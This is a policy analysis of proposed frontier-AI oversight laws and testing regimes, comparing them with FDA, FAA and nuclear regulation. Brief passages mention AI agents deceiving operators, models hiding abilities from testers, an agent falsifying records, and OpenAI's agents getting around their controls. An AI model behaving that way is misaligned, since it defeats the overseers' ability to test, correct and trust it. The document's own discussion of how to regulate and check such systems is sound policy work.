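Under OpenAI's blueprint, the testing center's role would be to recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would publish the center's findings and its own response, and would remain liable for severe harm. OpenAI argues that no single institution should stand between a company and the public. That concern is reasonable for any government office, especially one that can act in secret.

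Khan argues that without the power to withhold permission, the center would be "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" rather than a gate. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Khan thinks this arrangement would work well enough for most risks but would be weakest for catastrophes, which neither a published warning nor a damages award can undo.

The blueprint's deadline weakens the check further, especially when the center is busiest. Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation, and if the center missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

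The time limit could easily expire before testers finish. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the center had received all three on the same day and had two teams, each needing 21 days per model, the third model's test would have started on day 21 and finished on day 42. With a 30-day limit, its developer could have released it after nine days of testing.

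| Rule when the 30 days are up | Release if testing ends on day 42 | Release if testing drags on to day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | Day 30, partly tested | Day 30, partly tested |
| One 14-day extension | Day 42, fully tested | Day 44, partly tested |
| No release until testing ends | Day 42, fully tested | Day 180, fully tested |

Khan suggests either a limited extension or enough funding for the center to keep up. An extension seems the better default. Making developers wait indefinitely would let a slow or hostile agency block a model without giving a reason. Automatic release would reward a developer for handing over its documents late, though Congress could remove that reward by pausing the review period whenever the testers were waiting for the company.

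Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implied about $100 million a year for the center, ten times its 2026 budget. Even with that money, Khan expects the shortage of experts to be the main constraint, because AI companies pay them so well.

Hassabis proposes a 30-day review period but does not explain what would happen if the standards body needed longer. While reviews are voluntary, the developer could release the model anyway, but once passing is compulsory, an unfinished test would presumably keep the model off the market. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it does not make releases wait for a test.

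### Private verification organizations

Several proposals would give much of the checking to verification organizations, private bodies that government authorizes to judge developers against set standards. In an influential version, Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), government would authorize as many of these bodies as it saw fit, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer could choose to join one. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

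Ball thinks that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which kind of oversight works best, so he would try several competing overseers. They would oversee each developer as a whole, including models it uses only internally. He points out that developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule about one model soon goes out of date.

The scheme depends on how much developers fear being sued. Shavell's analysis suggests that they fear it least where the possible harm is greatest, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. They would value protection from lawsuits more for ordinary misuse such as fraud, where liability already works tolerably well. The public would give up some of that deterrent in return for closer oversight of catastrophic risks. This could be worthwhile if the private bodies were strict, but lenient ones would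 attract more members. Ball includes safeguards against bodies competing to lower their standards, though a reckless developer could still decline to join.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the private bodies and removes the choice. It would work as follows:

1. An organization submits its tests and methods to the under secretary, who licenses it if they are adequate and it is independent of the AI industry.
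2. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to the necessary records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

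Sending the report to both sides at once is useful because the developer can't hide a bad result or negotiate the wording. But the verifier can't stop a release, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a report, so it could launch several models in six months. If a new model made the last report's conclusion wrong, the verifier would have seven days after discovering this to tell the government, and customers might already be using the model.

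Developers would choose their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient fix. Victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so they would have almost no recourse against a verifier that was merely careless. The under secretary would therefore be mostly responsible for keeping verifiers honest.

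The requirement might also start late, because it would apply up to a year after the government first licensed a verifier with room for a client. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, so developers might not need a verifier for 18 months even if the government licensed one immediately afterward. If no organization qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

Khan questions whether a private market is needed. Governments use private assessors when they have too many companies to check, as the US government does with cloud computing services. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could probably start sooner, and they would not depend on the companies for fees. The events of June are a good argument for a private market, since government testers may be independent of the industry but not of the president.

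Government and outside groups could also divide the work. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that government experts might be best at testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to companies, whether the evaluators were private or not, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Amodei would accept either a government agency or licensed private testers.

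### What the decision-maker would have to show

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would decide alone whether to suspend a model. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, but could ignore the advice. The secretary's office ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June.

The procedure would be much better than it was then. A final order would have to include written facts and reasons, and every order would have to describe the dangerous circumstances, any fix that would resolve them, and the conditions for lifting the order. If the department had published test methods that applied to the case, it would have to use them first. If it hadn't published any, it could act without a technical assessment. A secretary who wants more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish.

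An order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The bill provides ways to set aside, limit or suspend an order, but unless one succeeded quickly, the model would stay offline while the company challenged the order. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the model would instead stay available until the government had persuaded a court, which would protect a company from another day like June 12. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but a judge would have to weigh technical evidence that experts dispute. If the model's weights were open, even a short delay could make the ruling useless.

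Both bills use the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk," and its meaning could decide many cases. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a "present or impending" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under this definition, only the risk has to be imminent, so a model that could help someone make a virus might qualify on the day of its release, even if making the virus would take a year. A judge who read the phrase in its everyday sense might instead want evidence that an attack was coming.

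Help with a weapon counts under the FRONTIER Act only if it is "not publicly available." This resembles Hoefer's incremental-risk test, and it would have given Anthropic an argument in June, when weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. But the bill's exemption for public information covers only information available from a source other than this kind of AI model, so a developer might lose if it argued that a competitor's chatbot gives the same help.

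The verifiers would instead judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could be weak. The model in the earlier example had an expected harm of $500 million, and its developer skipped a $100 million precaution that would have removed the danger. The model would still pass if its benefits were worth $2 billion. Under a better standard, the verifiers would also check whether the developer had skipped any precaution worth its cost.

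Hassabis would put the burden on the developer, whose model would have to pass. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. An uncertain result could keep a model off the market if a pass is required, whereas the model would stay on sale if the check relied on an emergency order. Hassabis doesn't specify a pass mark or a way to appeal. The tests will probably be wrong sometimes, and without an appeal, a developer that thought they were wrong would have no way to challenge the result.

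### Internal use

The proposals differ on models that a company uses but hasn't released. OpenAI would require evaluation only before public release. The blueprint would add periodic assessments of internal models by certified outsiders, who would report to the testing center but couldn't stop anything. Hassabis also ties his review to release, but he would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

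The FRONTIER Act would go further by having verifiers assess internal use and large developers send the government a summary of internal risks about every three months. An emergency order under the act could suspend training or internal use as well as release. Amodei's June plan covered only release, but in November he added training and internal use.

AB 1 comes closest to requiring a check at each step. Developers would have to assess and address severe risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Evaluators would work inside the largest companies, and California's Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. This amounts to a gate only if developers must wait for the evaluators' approval, rather than just finish their own assessment.

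Under SB 27, which deals with the pace of research, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, safety and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. The state could limit the computing power that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research. Such a delay would give legal force to something like the waiting period that Amodei recommends.

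If a company could use at most 40% of its chips for research, it could still double its research by doubling its chips. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would also allow absolute limits on how far capabilities advance, which would prevent this but require the state to measure progress well. He supports both SB 27 and AB 1, but says that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. An OpenAI employee he cites thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it limits research to a share of computing power.

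### Would federal law replace state law?

Congress could also remove state rules before its own are working. The Great American AI Act draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

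The sponsors want to spare developers a different set of rules in every state. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) makes the same case for the later bill, which would also set a single national standard. The burden of complying with all three state laws is modest so far because they are very similar. The burden would grow if California passed AB 1 and other states didn't follow.

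Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state law a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Discussing OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that a federal law could displace state laws immediately while its own tests and auditors took years to develop. If Congress combined the draft's three-year block with the FRONTIER Act's timetable, half of that period could pass before any developer needed a verifier. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement started.

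### The voluntary alternative

The Trump administration has so far chosen self-regulation. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft is not among the six. The pact had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed on some.

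By December 31, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, and it would write the standards that the auditor checked it against.

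In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the pact a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered. A voluntary pact reduces the risk of political retaliation that Londoño saw in the June executive order, because it gives officials no new power. But officials keep their existing powers, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic without any AI law.

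In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler argues that something beyond self-regulation has to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The largest companies have already weakened some of their earlier safety commitments, which supports his argument. Some people in the industry agree with him. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, wrote in December that industry standards were a good first step but not enough, and Microsoft has called for government evaluation of advanced models.

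### Would the biggest companies gain?

Critics suspect that leading developers want regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors more. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

Most of the proposals try to exempt small companies. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for companies with billions in revenue. The smallest of these companies would have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. A verifier that charged $5 million a year, roughly the price of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, would cost such a company about 0.3% of its revenue. Mowshowitz adds that the meaningful restrictions in California's bills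 would apply only to frontier developers and so would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

Incumbents would therefore probably not gain mainly from the cost of compliance. Khan is more concerned about who writes the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the testing center would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements, so the industry could shape what counts as dangerous even under a neutral law. Hassabis would also consult developers on the first tests, but he wants the standards body to build its own tests later and keep them private. He would put independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that even public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

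Open-weight developers have the strongest grounds for complaint. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so it would be very hard for a dangerous open model to pass a mandatory test that depended on safeguards. A hosted model with the same abilities could pass because its filters would stay in place. The hosted model would pose less risk, but the rule would also protect companies that sell hosted access from competition from free models.

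## Can a regulator judge a system it did not build?

Most of these proposals need someone outside the company to decide whether a model is too dangerous. A common objection is that outsiders can't do this well, because the developer has the knowledge, staff and computing power, and even its own engineers can't fully explain how the model works.

But regulators often judge things they could not build. The FDA doesn't invent drugs, and the FAA doesn't design airliners. Their records show how much of this objection is right and which parts are specific to AI.

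### What the developer knows

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) counts seven advantages that AI companies have over outsiders seeking information from them. Most debate has been about access to models and data, but the paper argues that the companies' advantages in expertise, computing power and internal tools get too little attention. If OpenAI gave a regulator the complete weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, the regulator would still need chips to run the model, software to test it on a large scale, and people who knew what to look for.

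*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise." Part of the reason is that government pay can't compete. Companies offer to share their expertise, but their advice is partly self-interested. The shortage isn't inevitable, however. Ball, who opposes a central government regulator, accepts that the American and British institutes had by most accounts hired able experts.

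Part of the gap is legal. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models that companies use only internally. A regulator needs facts such as the amount of training computation to show that a law covers a model, but it can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the regulator demand those facts first.

The gap in a regulator's knowledge is hardest to close where nobody has the knowledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates facts a regulator would understand if the company shared them from behavior that would remain obscure even after full disclosure. It argues that AI regulators rely on "interactional" expertise, which is enough to talk credibly with developers but not to build a model. This expertise starts to fall short as systems become more opaque, especially if a model can hide its abilities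 from testers.

This is a good reason to doubt any regulator that claims to understand a frontier model completely. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to the developer, whose executives don't fully understand the models either and make money by releasing them. Outsiders also sometimes notice what insiders miss. METR's researcher found a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks of working there.

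### The FDA and the applicant's evidence

The FDA judges new drugs by reviewing studies it does not run itself. The company that wants to sell a drug pays for laboratory, animal and human studies and submits the results to the agency, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review them. An AI regulator that worked this way would need far fewer staff and far less computing power than a developer, because its reviewers would only have to be able to find the weaknesses in the developer's evidence.

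In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering a process in which developers would release certain models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The June 2 executive order ruled out an FDA for AI, according to Just Security.

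Koonin thinks the comparison with drugs fails because a drug is a discrete product with a known chemical composition and a mechanism that scientists can test. People use a frontier model for thousands of purposes, and its developer may change it every week. Some users will also try to defeat the model's safeguards, whereas patients in a drug trial aren't trying to make the drug fail.

Speed is another problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so even a priority review of Fable 5 starting at its release would have ended after Opus 5.5 was on sale.

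The FDA's lighter system for over-the-counter medicines may suit AI updates better. More than 300,000 of these products are on the market, too many to review one by one, so the agency publishes what it calls "a kind of 'recipe book'" of acceptable ingredients, doses and labels for each class of drug. A company that follows the recipe can sell its product without further approval. An AI regulator could similarly list changes that a developer may make to an approved model without a new review, such as fixing a display fault, and changes that require one, such as training it further on hacking. The regulator would have to write the list carefully, because a change that looks minor can be dangerous.

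### The FAA and the 737 MAX

Amodei's preferred comparison is the FAA, which announced in August 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Brundage and colleagues write that aviation leaders supported the 1926 law that introduced compulsory certification because they believed aircraft couldn't reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

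The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself, so it authorizes some manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. Other countries' aviation authorities do the same, since these employees know the product best. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how this went wrong. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

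Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down, contributed to both crashes. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

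Some Boeing employees checking the plane for the FAA knew about important problems and raised them inside the company, but didn't tell the FAA because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced "undue pressure." The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in ways that helped Boeing.

The FAA approved the MAX as a new version of a plane it first certified in 1967, so its review concentrated on what had changed. The House report argues that this encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small, separate addition and to neglect its effects on other systems and on the pilots. Experts told a committee appointed by the transportation secretary that reviewing the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. But the inspector general agreed that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly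 with new technology in old designs. AI developers regularly add new tools and training to existing models, and a regulator that examined only the latest change could also miss its effects on the rest of the system.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep the novel and dangerous parts for itself. An AI regulator would find this difficult, because little about frontier models is well understood. It would also be under more pressure to delegate than the FAA was, because it would know even less about a model than the company that built it.

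The comparison with aviation is limited because an AI developer could answer every question honestly and still be unable to say why its model behaves as it does. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, could have explained MCAS to the FAA in full, and better communication might have prevented the crashes.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Since 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at American nuclear plants. Each plant has at least two, and in 2022 there were about 150 in total. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch repairs and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites them as a precedent for putting full-time auditors inside AI companies.

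Resident inspectors learn things that no company would put in an application, but they may also become friendly with the people they are supposed to check. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. It also limits how long they can stay at one plant. The limit was seven years in 2022 but is ten in a recent job advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site.

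This approach would work well for some parts of AI oversight. An inspector could check who has access to a model's weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alarms, and whether staff have skipped a required review. It would work less well for judging the model itself. A nuclear inspector can compare a reactor with its design and written operating limits, but nobody has written a similar limit for how often an AI agent may falsify its records before the company must shut it down.

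Nuclear oversight has also become lighter. In March 2026 the NRC voted to cut its annual baseline inspections from 2,018 hours to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation under the existing system to justify the cut. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plants will also lead their own security drills while the NRC observes. Lighter oversight may be reasonable for an industry with decades of evidence behind it, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

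### Measuring a risk and accepting it

A regulator has to estimate how dangerous a system is and then decide whether the danger is acceptable. The estimate requires scientific skill, but the decision depends on what people value, and scientists have no special authority over that. A biologist may be able to estimate how much a model would help an amateur make a virus, but can't use that expertise to settle how much delay to new medicines the public should accept to reduce the risk.

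Ball calls weighing the interests of different groups "fundamentally *political*" and thinks it is a job for legislatures. Ball's argument was mainly about industries that AI might disrupt, but it also applies to safety. A testing center that both measured a risk and set the limit on it could make a political choice in a technical report, where few voters would notice it.

Nuclear regulation offers a way to separate deciding how much risk is acceptable from judging whether a system meets that limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for "affirmative safety," under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below limits chosen in advance. Congress could set the limits for AI, or instruct an agency to set them in public, and technical staff would judge whether each model met them. Setting the limits before officials know whose models they will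 judge also makes it harder to favor or punish a particular developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. For instance, some models have tried to deceive their developers in experiments, but experts don't agree on how well this predicts their behavior in ordinary use. A regulator should therefore publish its estimate as a range and explain what the range depends on.

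### When to block a model

A simple rule shows how the estimate and the value judgment fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous. Let *B* be the benefit the public loses if the regulator blocks a safe model, and *H* the net harm if it releases a dangerous one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the loss occurs only if the model was safe. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. The regulator should block the model when releasing it would cost more:

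*p × H > (1 − p) × B*, which simplifies to *p > B / (B + H)*

Suppose that blocking a safe model would cost the public $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one would do $100 billion of net harm. The regulator should then block any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should block even a model that is 98% likely to be safe, because a 2% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, about twice the expected cost of blocking.

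The threshold depends on how long the block lasts. If a model is worth $100 million a week to the public, holding it back for three weeks costs $300 million and lowers the threshold to 0.3%. A year-long ban costs $5.2 billion and raises it to almost 5%. Officials can therefore justify a short hold on much weaker suspicions than a long ban, as long as the hold gives someone time to fix the problem, because only postponing the harm achieves much less.

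*H* also depends on what else is available. If people can already download another model that gives the same dangerous help, blocking this one prevents little harm, so *H* is small and the threshold is high. The rule also treats a $100 billion disaster as 100 times as bad as losing $1 billion in benefits. Voters who especially want to avoid irreversible disasters could reasonably give *H* more weight.

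### Twenty dangerous models in a thousand

The regulator never knows *p* for certain and has to estimate it from imperfect tests. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a fairly good test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Held back | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
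| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 (27%) of the 67 models the regulator holds back are dangerous. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a 5% error rate produces 49 false alarms. A company whose model failed could truthfully say that most models that fail are safe. But a failed model's 27% chance of being dangerous is still well above the 1% threshold, while a model that passes has only a 0.2% chance.

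Whether the test is worth using depends on how much harm a dangerous model would cause. The next table shows the total losses from all 1,000 models, with the cost of blocking each safe model still set at $1 billion.

| Harm from each dangerous model | Release all | Block those that fail | Block all | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $40 billion | $53 billion | $980 billion | Release all |
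| $100 billion | $2 trillion | $249 billion | $980 billion | Block those that fail |
| $1 trillion | $20 trillion | $2.05 trillion | $980 billion | Block all |

If the harm is small, the false alarms do more harm than the test prevents, and liability after release is probably a better tool. In the middle row, the test is very valuable even though most of the models it stops are safe. In the bottom row, the two dangerous models that get through would do so much damage that the test isn't good enough to rely on. People who agree about a test's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether to use it, because they differ on how bad the worst outcome would be.

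The regulator could test the 67 flagged models again. If the second test were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would clear about 47 of the 49 safe models, but also about two of the dangerous ones. In practice the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a second group of testers might misjudge a model for the same reason the first did. A different kind of examination, such as a trial with human users, would add more information than repeating the test.

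A real regulator would also have trouble learning its own error rate. With 50 new frontier models a year and the same share of dangerous ones, it would see about one dangerous model a year and miss one every ten years. It could go a long time without a disaster and not know whether its tests were good or it had been lucky.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Officials at a regulator who want to keep their jobs have a reason to block too many models. If they approve a model that then helps someone carry out an attack, everyone knows whom to blame, but if they block a safe model that would have sped up the search for a cancer drug, the patients it would have helped never find out.

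Suppose this bias leads an agency to count only a tenth of the benefits it prevents, because it will never get the blame for the rest. In the $100 billion example, its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Even a model that passes the test has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the agency would block all 1,000 models. The public would lose $980 billion instead of $249 billion, even though the agency's scientists had measured every risk correctly.

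The bias may be weaker for AI than for medicine, because AI companies are rich and can complain loudly, and customers notice when a popular model disappears. The FAA's managers had a cautious mission too, yet they sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. Congress could reduce the bias further by making the regulator publish the losses it expects from each delay, and by having someone check its past decisions. If the regulator blocks a model, and a competitor releases a very similar one elsewhere and nothing goes wrong for a year, that is some evidence, though not proof, that the block was a mistake.

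### Capture

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ball stresses that this can happen without corruption. Officials meet the same company experts week after week, depend on them for technical explanations, and gradually adopt their view of which risks matter. Capture is especially likely in complicated technical fields, so frontier AI should be very prone to it.

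Industry funding can make capture worse. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reviews the record of FINRA, the industry-funded brokerage regulator on which Hassabis modeled his proposal. A former FINRA enforcement chief said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted," FINRA labeled none. A consulting firm that works for securities lawyers counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

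Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. Ball worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, would press a central regulator to slow AI down or require licensed professionals to check its answers. They could present these demands as safety measures. A law that limited the regulator to a few catastrophic risks, as Amodei proposes, would give them fewer grounds for making them.

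Hiring is the hardest part of the problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the American testing center because he had once worked at Anthropic. A ban on former employees would make the regulator more independent but less competent. Better remedies are waiting periods, rules against owning shares, and limits on how long anyone oversees one company. Bank and nuclear regulators already use some of these.

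### Political favoritism

A regulator can be independent of industry and still do what politicians want. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic have increased this worry, as have reports that the White House had asked people at the American testing center to report to it informally. Recent events at older agencies suggest that a regulator's reputation and legal status give it only limited protection from political pressure.

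FDA scientists and their immediate supervisors have nearly always made approval decisions. PBS describes a new program that promises decisions in as little as one month on drugs that support "U.S. national interests." Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* says that senior officials, not staff reviewers, vote on these drugs, and that staff had to rush to vet two companies for the program in time for a White House press conference. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says instead that reviewers make independent recommendations and that the usual drug center still makes the final decision.

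Political appointees can also keep a product off the market. According to an internal FDA memo described in BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026), a former acting head of the agency's drug center repeatedly overruled career scientists to stop a drug's approval and did not document the evidence for doing so.

The NRC was an independent agency until 2025. That June, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of its Democratic members. Hanson was the first commissioner fired by a president since the agency was created in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson said the firing was illegal, while the White House said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, adds that the White House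 now reviews all the commission's draft rules.

Making an AI regulator formally independent would therefore help less than it once seemed to. Rules that make interference visible may last longer. The regulator's technical staff could publish their finding, with dangerous details removed, before any political appointee acts on it. An official who overruled them would have to give written reasons, and the company could appeal to a court. A determined president could still ignore these rules, but other companies, Congress and judges would have a record to examine.

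Ball's competing private bodies would make it harder for a president to control the whole system, but they would depend more on the companies that chose them. In a mixed system, private testers would measure the risk and a public official would decide under published limits. This would divide the power without leaving the final decision to anyone the developer pays.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

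A safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, could reduce the knowledge gap by giving the developer a reason to share what it knows. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests requiring one before development begins. If the developer had to persuade the regulator before going ahead, withholding useful evidence would only delay its product.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model won't give an amateur substantial help in making a virus." The developer then supports the claim with separate arguments and evidence:

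- It removed hazardous material from the training data, and later tests found that little of the knowledge remained.
- Volunteers who used the model did no better on a similar laboratory task than volunteers who used web search.
- Skilled attackers spent a stated number of hours trying to get past its filters and failed.

The reviewers look for the weakest step. They might object that the trial had too few volunteers to detect a real difference, or that the attackers had too little time. They can make these objections without understanding every calculation inside the model, but they have to know how tests fail, and they should be able to run some tests of their own.

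*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation. It says the usual practice in AI is to assume a deployment is valid until something goes wrong, and then to collect evidence. It recommends deciding at the start what evidence will show compliance, how much is enough, and what happens when practice departs from the plan. This would prevent a developer from running ten tests and basing its argument on the three with the best results.

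Moving the burden of proof to the developer changes who has to resolve the uncertainty, but not how much risk the public should accept. After an unclear result, the developer must produce better evidence before it can go ahead, and it can usually do this faster than a small agency.

Safety cases can fail the way the FAA's review of the 737 MAX did, because the company writes the argument and the regulator may not notice what is missing. The House report gives the earlier example of Boeing's 787, which authorities grounded in January 2013 after batteries on two planes ignited. Investigators later found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. An AI regulator would therefore need people whose job is to look for dangers the developer left out.

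The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Tests can't prove that a model is safe, so a regulator that demanded certainty would in effect ban every frontier model. It could instead ask the developer to show that the risk is below a stated limit, or that strong controls would contain the model if it misbehaved. OpenAI's agents got around their controls in July, so reviewers should test the controls as well.

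A regulator can also make a developer prove something only if the developer needs its permission. Koonin notes that bank supervisors have leverage because banks depend on government for charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. AI companies don't depend on government in these ways, but most frontier developers want to sell to American customers, so a rule covering every model on sale in the United States would still give the regulator considerable leverage.

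Interpretability research could eventually narrow the knowledge gap by showing what a model has learned and how it will act in unfamiliar conditions. Koonin doubts that models will always be this opaque and wants governments to fund the research, because companies have too little reason to pay for findings that everyone can use. Until the research makes more progress, developers will have to base their safety cases mainly on how a model behaves and how well they can contain it.
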